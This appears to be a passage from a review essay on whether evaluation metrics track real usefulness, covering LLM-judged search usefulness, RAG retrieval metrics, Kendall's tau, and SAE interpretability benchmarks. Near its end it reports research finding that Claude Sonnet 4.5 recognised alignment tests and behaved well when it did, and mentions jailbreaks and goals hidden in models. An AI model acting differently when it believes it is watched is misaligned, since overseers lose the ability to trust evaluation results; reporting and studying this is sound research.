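Searchers rarely have time to rate every page, so in *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document*, Wang, Xuan and colleagues (2025) had a language model estimate usefulness. The model received the search task, the text of each page a person had clicked on, the order of clicks and the time spent reading. It picked out the most useful pages, then the next most useful, until it had graded them all. To reduce the effect of the order in which the model saw the pages, they ran each step five times, changing the order each time, and took a majority vote.

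In one laboratory dataset, relevance labels from outside annotators correlated at 0.32 with the searchers' own usefulness ratings. The correlation was 0.35 for usefulness labels from outside annotators and 0.38 for those from GPT-4o. These improvements are small, and even the best labels were a poor substitute for the searchers' own ratings.

The labels also helped a little in predicting satisfaction from a commercial search engine's logs. Predictions based only on users' behaviour had an F1 score of 0.53 (F1 combines precision and recall). The best score was 0.58 with relevance labels added and 0.59 with usefulness labels added. The satisfaction ratings came from experts who reviewed the searches, not from the people who had made them.

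It isn't clear how much of the gain came from asking about usefulness, because the model that judged usefulness was also given the time people had spent on each page, while the relevance labels did not use that information. *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation* (2025) also combines language models with clicks and reading times. Both methods need records of people using the results, so unlike ordinary test collections, they cannot score a new search system before anyone has tried it.

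### When a language model reads the results

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages and a language model uses them to write an answer. The user may never see the ranked list, so the question becomes whether a better retrieval score leads to a better answer.

In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) argue that metrics designed for human readers are poorly suited to retrieval for language models, because an irrelevant passage that a person can skip may mislead a model. They gave six models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones, which were either easy to dismiss or highly distracting. Both sets would get the same score on the usual metrics, but accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower with the distracting passages. In a test of passage order with one of the models, accuracy was lowest when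 the relevant passage was in the middle, while nDCG fell steadily as the passage moved down the list.

Their alternative metric gives each passage a utility $u$. For a relevant passage, this is the probability that the model attempts an answer when given only that passage. For an irrelevant one, it is the same probability with a minus sign, because any answer would be unfounded. With $k$ passages, the simpler version of the metric is

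$$UDCG = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i u_i^{+} + \frac{\gamma}{k}\sum_i u_i^{-}\right)$$

where $u_i^{+}$ and $u_i^{-}$ are the positive and negative utilities, $\gamma$ is usually 1/3, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. It correlated with answer accuracy up to 36% better than traditional metrics did. However, the utilities depend on the model that reads the passages, so a new model needs new ones.

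The search may also find good passages that never reach the model. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) examines systems that trim the retrieved text to fit a length limit. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, the share of the necessary passages in the top five explained only 8.5% of the variation in answer quality. Also accounting for whether the answer survived the trimming raised this to 25.7%. Even when all the necessary passages were in the top five, the trimming removed the answer 27% of the time.

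Language models, like human searchers, can also compensate for poor retrieval. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 retrieval systems with four ways of generating answers, and measured how many of the key facts each answer covered. It scored retrieval with a version of nDCG that gives less credit for repeated facts. On requests for long reports, the correlation between this score and the number of key facts covered was 0.81 when the generator searched once, using the original request, and 0.29 when it repeatedly looked for gaps and searched again. With only 15 systems, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.26 to 0.70.

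For example, one retrieval system scored 0.35 and another scored 0.65. With a single search, answers from the weaker system covered 45% of the key facts and answers from the stronger one covered 58%. With repeated searches, both covered 49%.

Samuel and colleagues recommend scoring how many facts the retrieved documents cover instead of how relevant they are. When individual report requests were answered using a single search, the fact-based score had a correlation of 0.56 with the facts covered in the answers, compared with 0.14 for ordinary nDCG, which measures relevance. But when they averaged over topics to compare whole systems, the correlation for ordinary nDCG was 0.85. Relevance scores were therefore a reasonable guide to which system to use, but not to which requests it would answer well.

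A score that correlates with answer quality may still be a poor basis for decisions. In *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026) gave credit only to relevant passages with evidence that directly helped answer the question. They ranked 11 retrieval systems on 18 topics by retrieval score and by answer quality, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). With this scoring, tau rose from 0.24 to 0.35 when the model Qwen graded the answers, and to 0.42 when Claude did. With so few topics, either rise could be due to chance.

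Choosing a retrieval system by the new score did not improve answers on other topics when the generator had its standard instructions. It helped when the instructions encouraged covering more distinct facts, adding 5.8 percentage points to the share of essential facts covered as measured with Qwen and 3.2 as measured with Claude. Ghosh and colleagues also fit 60 linear models to predict answer quality on new topics from retrieval scores, and all of them did worse than guessing the average.

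They then removed passages without good evidence before passing the rest to the generator. Compared with removing similar passages at random, this raised the answers' scores by 2.9 points when Qwen graded them, but not at all when Claude graded the same answers. Whether better retrieval appears to help can therefore depend on which model does the grading.

A high grade from a language model does not ensure that people will find an answer useful, either. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, built a research assistant that writes reports tailored to its user's interests. It did well on automatic tests with simulated users. The team then watched 21 computer science researchers use it for 90 minutes each. These participants were satisfied with 73% of what it produced, but their complaints revealed nine common problems that the automatic tests had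 missed, such as overstating someone's expertise or suggesting changes that strayed from the question.

Balepur and colleagues asked four language models to predict which outputs people had disliked, giving them a definition of each problem and six examples. None of the models did significantly better than always guessing "liked", which would be right two thirds of the time because the test had two liked outputs for every disliked one. More training data or better instructions might help, but the researchers learned which problems to test for only by watching people use the system.

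## How is agreement between a metric and usefulness measured?

Researchers usually check a metric against usefulness by measuring both for the same set of tools, ranking the tools by each measure and comparing the two rankings. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, used Kendall's tau to compare rankings by retrieval score with rankings by answer quality. Tau is simple to compute but easy to misread, especially when there are few tools or the tools differ greatly in quality.

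### Counting pairs in the same order

Tau looks at every possible pair of tools. With $n$ tools there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If the two rankings agree on which tool is better for $C$ of these pairs and disagree for $D$ of them, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose researchers rank five tools by a metric and by how much they help auditors:

| Tool | Rank by metric | Rank by usefulness |
|---|---|---|
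| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 |

The rankings place A and B in opposite orders, and also D and E. The other eight pairs are in the same order in both rankings, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, which follows from the account of tau in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008). In the example, this share is 80%. It is often easier to interpret than tau. If tau is 0.3, someone who uses the metric to choose between two randomly selected tools will pick the more useful one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

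### How high must tau be to stand out from chance?

Two unrelated rankings will agree to some extent by luck. Over many such rankings tau averages zero, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* gives its variance as

$$\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}$$

With more than ten tools, chance values of tau roughly follow a normal distribution, so about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. For 13 tools, the variance is 62/1404 = 0.044 and the standard deviation is 0.21, which puts the limit at 0.41. The limit falls as the number of tools rises:

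| Number of tools | Tau must exceed | Share of pairs in the same order at that value |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.41 | 71% |
| 30 | 0.25 | 63% |
| 90 | 0.14 | 57% |

Five tools are too few for the normal approximation, but the exact probability is easy to calculate. Of the 120 ways to order five tools, 14 give a tau of 0.6 or more, so a useless metric would do at least as well as the one in the example 12% of the time. *The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient* (Abdi, 2007) gives 0.80 as the lowest significant value for five items in a one-tailed test for positive agreement. A two-tailed test at the 5% level would require the rankings to match perfectly.

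A tau above the limit can still be too weak to be much use in practice. With 90 tools, a tau of 0.15 is statistically significant, but the metric ranks the better of two tools higher less than 58% of the time. The formula also treats the tools as independent, but 90 variants of a few designs provide less evidence than 90 unrelated tools, so the true limit for them may be higher.

### What can distort the result

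Noise in either measure pulls the correlation down. Suppose experimenters estimate each tool's usefulness from a handful of auditing sessions. Some of the differences between tools will come from which auditors happened to use them, and no metric can predict that. For an ordinary linear correlation $r$, the standard attenuation formula is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

where $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences between the tools. If the true correlation is 0.8, the metric's reliability is 0.9 and the usefulness measure's is 0.4, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Running four times as many sessions would raise the second reliability to about 0.73 and the observed correlation to about 0.65.

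Tau behaves similarly. When the two sets of scores are jointly normal, its expected value is $(2/\pi)\arcsin r$, so in this example noise would lower it from 0.59 to 0.32. A low tau may therefore mean that the metric is poor or that the experiment was too small. (The attenuation formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same language model grades both, shared errors can push the correlation up instead.)

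Search researchers can estimate how much noise distorts the ranking of systems. Urbano and Marrero (2017), in *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation between the Test Collection Results*, developed estimators of the rank correlation (tau) between systems' average scores on a test collection and their true averages, which can't be observed directly.

Tau can also be low for an accurate metric if the tools being compared have similar scores. Suppose usefulness always lies within 5 points of the metric. Four tools that score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on the metric have usefulness of 25, 35, 65 and 75, so tau is 1. Four other tools score 50, 52, 54 and 56, with errors of the same size and in the same order, so their usefulness is 55, 47, 59 and 51. Only three of the six pairs agree and tau is 0, though the metric is just as accurate. A researcher could raise tau just by adding a few broken tools to widen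 the range of scores. Sanderson cites work showing that a wide range makes a high tau more likely, which makes it hard to set one threshold for every experiment.

A third factor can make a metric correlate with usefulness even when the metric can't identify the more useful tools for a given model. Suppose four tools are built for a small language model and four for a large one, and all the large-model tools score higher on both the metric and usefulness. Among the tools for each model, the metric is no better than chance, so it ranks half the pairs in the same order as usefulness does. But all 16 pairs that combine a small-model tool with a large-model tool agree, which brings the total to 22 of 28 and tau to 0.57. That is high enough to pass the one-tailed test in Abdi's table, but the metric would not help anyone choose a tool for a particular model.

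The remedy is to calculate tau separately within groups of similar tools and average the results. When Wang and colleagues did this for 90 SAEs, tau fell only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.25.

Finally, good agreement overall can hide disagreement among the best tools, which are the ones people usually have to choose between. Yilmaz and colleagues give an example with eight search systems whose correct order is 1 to 8. One test ranks them 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 and another ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6. Each gets five pairs wrong, so tau is 0.64 for both, but only the second test puts the best system first.

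They found the same problem in real data from TREC's 1999 campaign, where they compared MAP scores based on the full judgements with scores based on far fewer:

| Documents judged from each system | Tau, all systems | Tau, best ten | Tau, worst ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.73 | −0.38 | 0.96 |
| Top 6 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.91 |

Search researchers often treat rankings with a tau of 0.9 or more as effectively equivalent. The scores in the second row are within rounding of that threshold, but they are little help in ordering the ten best systems.

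Yilmaz and colleagues proposed a variant called AP correlation, which penalises mistakes near the top more heavily:

$$\tau_{ap} = \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{C(i)}{i-1} - 1$$

Here $C(i)$ is the number of systems above rank $i$ that are actually better than the system at rank $i$. In the example with eight systems, AP correlation is 0.24 for the test that scrambles the top half and 0.77 for the one that scrambles the bottom half. AP correlation has the same expected value as tau when mistakes are spread evenly down the list.

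### How search researchers tested their own measures

Much of the work on the reliability of search metrics is about whether a different assessor or set of topics would change the result.

Voorhees's *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000) tested the effect of changing assessors on a much larger scale than Lesk and Salton, who had used three search configurations. For each topic, two extra assessors judged a sample of up to 200 documents that the original assessor had called relevant and 200 that the original assessor had rejected. This let Voorhees build many complete sets of judgements, by choosing one of the three assessors for each topic, and rank the systems under each set.

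The assessors often disagreed, with an overlap of only about 0.4 between their judgements, but the system rankings barely changed. TREC's *Consistency*, a summary slide, gives a mean tau of 0.938, meaning about 97% of pairs of systems stayed in the same order. One likely reason is that a strict assessor lowers every system's score, which can leave their order unchanged.

However, Sanderson describes a later study with three kinds of assessor in which this stability did not always hold. Subject experts ranked the systems similarly whether or not they knew the document collection intimately, but assessors without subject expertise ranked the systems differently.

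Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated Voorhees's experiment on a popular test collection from 2019. Eight search researchers judged the relevance of short passages for 43 topics on a four-grade scale. They saw only the query, with no description of what the searcher wanted, so they couldn't tell, for example, whether someone searching for "dog day afternoon meaning" was asking about the phrase or the film.

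Overlap fell to 0.15, but tau was still about 0.88 to 0.90. Systems based on large language models, or trained to imitate them, varied most in position, and some dropped significantly under the new judgements. Parry and colleagues also scored the new assessors' judgements against the original ones, as if they were search results. The assessors reached an nDCG of about 0.81, and the best search systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80. At that level, a higher score may only mean that a system matches the original assessors' opinions more closely. This risk grows as researchers keep optimising for the same test.

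Language models can also replace the assessors. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments* (2024) compared a language model's judgements with human judgements on 77 sets of results from 19 teams. The two produced highly correlated system rankings, though the human assessors were stricter.

Changing the topics matters more. Buckley and Voorhees (2000), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, estimated each measure's error rate, roughly how often it leads to the wrong conclusion about which of two systems is better. They advised using at least 25 topics and preferably 50. Precision over the top 30 documents had about twice the error rate of average precision. For precision over the top 10, they recommended many more than 50 topics or a very large difference in scores. Average precision is probably more stable because it uses the positions of all relevant documents, while the other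 two measures only count those above a cutoff.

Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, estimated how often a second set of topics of the same size would reverse which of two systems scored higher. They measured this for up to 25 topics, extrapolated to larger sets, and found higher error rates than they had expected. According to Radlinski and Craswell's account of this work, two systems' MAP scores on 50 topics had to differ by 0.05 to 0.06 before researchers could trust the direction of the difference. That is about as large as the gaps between the real systems in several of the user experiments. Sanderson reports that Voorhees later found that even statistically significant differences occasionally reversed, with one system significantly better on one set of topics and significantly worse on another.

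In 2006, Sakai proposed comparing metrics by their discriminative power, the share of system pairs whose scores on a metric differ by a statistically significant amount. The test resamples the topics many times to estimate how large a difference could arise by chance. With 20 systems there are 190 pairs, so a metric that separates 114 of them has a discriminative power of 60%. A metric with more power needs fewer topics to detect the same improvement.

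Otero, Parapar and Ferro (2023), in *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels*, studied ways of choosing which documents to judge when there isn't enough money to judge them all. The methods that best preserved the ranking of systems, measured by tau, were not always the ones that best preserved the significant differences between systems, measured by discriminative power.

High discriminative power is not evidence that a metric measures anything worthwhile. The average length of the documents returned might separate many pairs of search engines, but few people would choose a search engine on that basis. Similarly, researchers can measure the sparsity of an SAE very precisely, so sparsity will reliably distinguish SAEs even if they are equally useful to an auditor.

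### When two proxies agree

Researchers often validate a new metric by showing that it agrees with an established one. Yilmaz and colleagues give the example of bpref, the score that Allan and colleagues used to build their result lists. Its inventors used tau to show that it ranked systems in much the same order as average precision did. That agreement is a good reason to substitute bpref for average precision, but it doesn't show whether either score predicts how well people search. To test that, Allan and colleagues had to watch people work with lists of different quality.

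Agreement does not carry over from one link to the next, even when both links are real. Suppose a new metric has a linear correlation of 0.8 with an old one, and the old one has a correlation of 0.5 with usefulness. The new metric's correlation with usefulness must then lie in the range

$$0.8\times 0.5 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.5^2)}$$

which runs from −0.12 to 0.92. The new metric could be better than the old one, or worthless. And if nobody has tested the old metric against usefulness, its agreement with the new one does not narrow the possibilities at all.

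Two proxies may also agree because they have the same flaw. Average precision and nDCG usually rely on the same relevance judgements. If assessors count marginal documents as relevant but searchers ignore them, both scores will be higher for systems that return more of them. Two interpretability scores could agree for a similar reason if both depend on the same language model's descriptions of features.

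## Do better interpretability scores lead to better results on tasks?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with higher automated interpretability scores tend to be slightly better for steering a language model's output. Better reconstruction does not reliably predict better results elsewhere, and simpler methods outperform SAEs on several tasks. These findings have started a dispute about whether usefulness is the right standard for interpretability research.

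### Scoring 200 SAEs in eight ways

When developers propose a new kind of SAE, they usually report how well it reconstructs a model's activations at a given sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to see whether improvements in that score carry over to anything else. They trained seven kinds of SAE on two language models, with dictionaries of 4,000 to 65,000 features and between 20 and 1,000 features active at once. Their main results come from Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. They used eight measures:

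| Measure | What a good result means |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model predicts text almost as well with the rebuilt activations |
| Automated interpretability | A language model can predict from a description where a feature is active |
| Sparse probing | One feature is enough to detect a known property, such as positive sentiment |
| Feature absorption | A feature for words starting with S has no arbitrary gaps |
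| RAVEL | Editing features can move Paris to Japan while its language stays French |
| Spurious correlation removal | Switching off a few features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Switching off one category's features affects the detection of that category only |
| Unlearning | Suppressing features removes knowledge of biology but little else |

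SAE developers already used loss recovered and automated interpretability. The other six measures need a concept that the experimenters know in advance. To measure spurious correlation removal, for example, they train a classifier to recognise professions from data in which profession and gender are correlated, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They then zero the 20 features most closely linked to gender. If those features hold everything the SAE represents about gender and nothing else, the classifier has to rely on profession and becomes more accurate.

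The rankings changed most for the Matryoshka SAE. During training, a small set of its features has to reconstruct the activations on its own, as does a larger set that includes it, and so on. The small set has to learn broad concepts, so more specific features are less likely to absorb parts of them. With fewer than 100 features active, Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of the seven kinds on reconstruction. But at the usual sparsity levels, they did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation.

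Other rankings also changed with the metric. Gated SAEs reconstructed activations better than SAEs trained with p-annealing but showed more absorption. The original ReLU design was the worst at reconstruction, but it was the best at sparse probing when more than 200 features were active.

The usual scores can also mislead someone choosing the size of an SAE. As the number of features rose from 4,000 to 65,000, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every design. But absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and most designs also got worse at removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs split a concept such as gender into many narrow features, so switching off a few of them leaves much of the concept in place.

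SAEBench is good evidence that the usual scores can't substitute for the other measures. It is weaker evidence about usefulness, because most of those measures are proxies too. Karvonen and colleagues describe sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic, and no one used the SAEs to find or correct a real fault. The results also depend on the model. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka design lost its advantage in removing spurious correlations, perhaps because the model barely represents concepts such as professions.

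### Do SAEs with clearer features steer better?

Steering means changing a model's output by adding a chosen direction to its activations. If an SAE has a feature for cake, adding that feature's direction should make the model talk about cake. Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with higher automated interpretability scores steer models better. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity.

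For each SAE, they scored 1,000 features for interpretability and picked 100 at random to test for steering. They changed the activations $x$ to

$$x_{\text{steer}} = x + \alpha\, m_f v_f$$

where $v_f$ is the feature's direction, $m_f$ sets its normal scale (for example, its highest activation) and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The model answered ten ordinary instructions at six strengths. Wang and colleagues chose the best strength using five of the instructions and scored the answers to the other five.

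A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it included the concept ($C$), whether it followed the instruction ($I$) and whether it was fluent ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

An answer rated 2 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency scores 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so an answer that mentions cake in every sentence still scores zero if it is gibberish.

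Across all 90 SAEs, Kendall's tau between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). A correlation this strong would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0002), but the SAE with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score in only about 65% of pairs.

The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs:

| Features active at once | Tau | 95% interval | Tau after choosing features that steer well |
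|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 | 0.01 |

(In a 2025 preprint, Wang and colleagues printed a range of −0.37 to 0.37 beside the figure of 0.54. That is where tau would usually fall if the two scores were unrelated. The intervals above are from the version published in 2026 and are ranges around the estimates.)

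Each row covers only 15 SAEs, so the trend is uncertain. Each row also mixes SAEs for three language models, which can raise tau on its own. Within single models, tau was 0.22, 0.46 and 0.31, so differences between models don't explain the whole link. But those figures mix levels of sparsity, and sparser SAEs may be better on both measures. To rule out both explanations, a researcher would have to compare SAEs for the same model at the same sparsity, and the experiment has only five SAEs for each such combination.

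The two scores would probably also agree somewhat even if clear features were no better for steering, because both depend on a language model's description of the feature. If the model describes a feature for cake as "birthdays", predictions of where the feature is active will be poor, and steering will also appear to fail because the answers mention cake instead of birthdays.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the link was weak because many features hardly affect the output, however clear their meaning. They looked for influential features by amplifying each one and measuring how the model's confidence in its most likely next word changed. With $p_{\max}$ as that word's probability, the change is

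$$\Delta C = -\log p_{\max}^{\text{after}} + \log p_{\max}^{\text{before}}$$

If amplifying a feature raises the top probability from 0.6 to 0.9, $\Delta C$ is about −0.41. They ranked features by the absolute value of $\Delta C$, tested several groups of features for each SAE, and kept the group that steered best. Average steering scores more than doubled, for example from 0.13 to 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B, though some of that gain may come from keeping the best of several noisy results.

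With these features, tau fell to 0.08, and the interval of −0.06 to 0.22 includes zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively, but they did not test this directly. They compared the new steering scores with the same interpretability score as before, which describes the whole SAE. The result shows that an SAE's average interpretability is a poor predictor of how well its best steering features work. Within one SAE, features with clearer descriptions might still steer better.

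All these steering scores are low on a scale with a maximum of 2. A rank correlation shows which SAEs are better than others, but not whether any of them is good enough to use.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Researchers test whether SAEs are worth using by comparing them with methods that need no SAE. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced the steering test that Wang and colleagues used. It compared how well SAEs and several alternatives could make two Gemma models include a given concept in their output, using 500 concepts for each of four locations in the models. Prompting, or telling the model in words to include the concept, worked best, followed by fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples. SAEs were not competitive.

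AxBench also tests whether a method can detect a concept in text. One of the best methods here was among the simplest. It averages the activations for texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average for texts that don't, and uses the difference as the concept's direction:

$$w = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i} h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j} h_j^{-}$$

where $h_i^{+}$ and $h_j^{-}$ are activations from texts with and without the concept. This method beat SAEs at both detection and steering. It needs labelled examples, but Wu and colleagues used only 144 per concept and had a language model write most of them.

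The comparison partly tested the labels, because Wu and colleagues used existing descriptions to match features to concepts, and a good feature with a bad description would fail. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the descriptions with tags that people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature that was active on posts tagged "baseball" and on few others received that label. They removed features that had little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each.

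With these changes, SAEs scored almost as well on AxBench as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but still scored below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that prompting has an unfair advantage because these models were trained to follow instructions. They also found that SAEs with many active features could steer well, which suggests that sparsity matters less than Wang and colleagues' results imply.

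Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that AxBench underestimated SAEs, but not that SAEs are the better choice. They selected the features with the clearest labels, while LoRA was scored on AxBench's own list of concepts. Their method also needs labelled data, whereas a major attraction of SAEs is that they need none. Someone with thousands of tagged posts about baseball could train a different method on them instead.

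SAEs have done no better at probing, which means training a simple classifier on a model's activations to detect a property of the text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAEs with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. They expected SAEs to help most in difficult conditions, because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn something irrelevant.

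In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, SAEs beat other methods on some of the 113 datasets, but with that many datasets any method will win a few by luck. The more informative test was adding SAEs to a set of other methods, which did not consistently improve the combined result. This is close to a direct test of downstream usefulness. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also warns that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

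### Why Google DeepMind reduced its work on SAEs

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more realistic test, detecting users who ask a chatbot for help with something harmful. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the test prompts used unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training), and others looked harmful but were innocent.

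An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, was almost perfect even on the new prompts. Classifiers that used a few SAE features did nearly as well on familiar prompts but worse than the probe on the new ones, where Smith and colleagues had predicted they would do better.

They also found a case in which the interpretability score and the task result moved in opposite directions. They retrained their SAEs, which had learned from ordinary text, on chatbot conversations, and the SAEs became better at detecting harmful requests. But when they reset some of the features before retraining, the automated interpretability score sometimes fell, possibly because the new features had less training than the ones they replaced. The score also counted many features unrelated to harmful requests.

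SAEs did help the team find irrelevant differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as brackets at the end. The team removed these differences before comparing the methods, which slightly favoured the linear probe because they could no longer mislead it. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods can detect such problems about as well.

Smith and colleagues decided to make basic SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and other groups' failures in probing, steering and unlearning. They argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat simpler methods.

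Discussing the results, Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the probing test doesn't show whether SAEs work. Even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not produce better classifiers, because a classifier that uses a few concepts doesn't necessarily generalise better than one that uses many. On this view, the experiment showed a limit of interpretability in general, and there was little reason to expect interpretability to help with this task.

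A member of the DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful requests, so a failure there still counts against SAEs. The gap also suggested that either the SAEs had missed the relevant concept or the model had no single concept of harmful intent. The data fit both explanations, so the experiment is better evidence about which tool to use for detecting harmful requests than about whether SAEs describe the model correctly.

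Marks thinks a fairer test would have people use their understanding of the features. Suppose a classifier meant to predict profession relies on gender, and the two are perfectly correlated in all the available data. A person could read the feature descriptions and switch off the features about gender. But Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also does well on the demonstration task, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often in practice, because people could usually put the same effort into collecting better data.

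### Finding concepts no one was looking for

In probing and steering, the experimenters choose the concept beforehand. An SAE doesn't require this, so it might be most useful when people don't know what to look for. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, gives the DeepMind team's later view that SAEs are a powerful tool for this kind of discovery. When the team knows what it wants to study, it prefers to collect examples of it and use simpler methods.

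As evidence, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists cases in which SAEs revealed something unexpected. One study found that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing. Others used SAEs to uncover a goal that researchers had hidden in a model, or to find signs that a model was planning ahead.

These cases show that SAEs can lead to discoveries, but not that SAEs work better than other methods for this. In the discussion with Marks, one participant pointed out that it was still unclear whether SAEs suggest better ideas than methods that take fewer resources, including those that don't need access to a model's activations. To settle this, researchers would have to compare discoveries made with and without SAEs, as some auditing games do.

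An SAE's ability to discover concepts is also hard to score. Six of SAEBench's eight measures depend on concepts that someone has already labelled, so an SAE gets no credit on them for finding an important concept that nobody has labelled. The automated interpretability score covers unlabelled concepts too, but a trivial feature scores as high as an important one if both are equally easy to predict.

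### Is usefulness the right standard?

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability research should be judged by what it enables people to do. They call research actionable if it guides decisions with a purpose outside interpretability, such as how to change a model's training data or when a doctor should overrule the model. They ask researchers to specify the decision and show that it leads to better results than ordinary methods such as prompting. They criticize comparing interpretability methods only with one another as "grading on a curve".

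Orgad and colleagues' best argument is that practical use also tests whether an explanation is true. An explanation can look convincing and still be an artefact of the method that produced it. If someone uses it to make a change that works as predicted, it is more likely to be correct. This doesn't require every project to have an immediate use, and they say that exploratory work remains valuable.

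Nanda supports the same standard with the DeepMind team's experience. The team spent much of 2024 reducing SAEs' reconstruction error. Zero error would have been excellent, but no one expected to reach it, and no one knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team says it learned far more from testing SAEs on tasks such as probing and unlearning.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes a case where interpretability was useful. Anthropic's alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers weakened this ability by subtracting a direction from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This simple form of steering was enough, and SAEs did no better.

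The strongest reply is that no one can tell in advance which research will be useful. Orgad and colleagues attribute this view to the interpretability researcher David Bau, who defends work driven by curiosity. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gave the examples of Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories. If researchers keep only what works within a few years, they might abandon ideas like these.

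*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects to the comparisons themselves. Interpretability methods require extra steps, such as training an SAE, but have to compete with methods that don't study a model's internals. Researchers then continue only the work that beat the alternatives, even if other work taught them more about the model.

The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research has sometimes been very fruitful and wants part of the field to keep doing it. But it argues that too many researchers already prefer this kind of work, and that there may be little time left to prepare for very advanced AI. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much time remains and whether researchers can recognise a promising idea before it has proved useful, and experiments on today's SAEs can't settle either question.

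Results on tasks can show whether a particular score is a good guide for a particular purpose, and people who value understanding need that evidence too. Neither SAEBench nor AxBench tests whether people understand a model better when they use an SAE with a higher automated interpretability score.

Predictions are one way to test understanding. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability can reveal faults that ordinary tests miss, because two models may give the same answers for different reasons. But they accept an explanation only if it could be proved wrong, holds up when others repeat the work, and predicts something new. The DeepMind team also accepts a successful prediction as evidence of progress, even if it has no immediate use.

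Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine "el doctor". Researchers find a neuron that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form, and suspect that the model associates doctors with men. But if every doctor in their examples is a man, the neuron might respond to men in general, which would not be a bias. The two explanations fit the examples equally well but predict different results for sentences about men in other jobs.

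## How reliable are the interpretability scores themselves?

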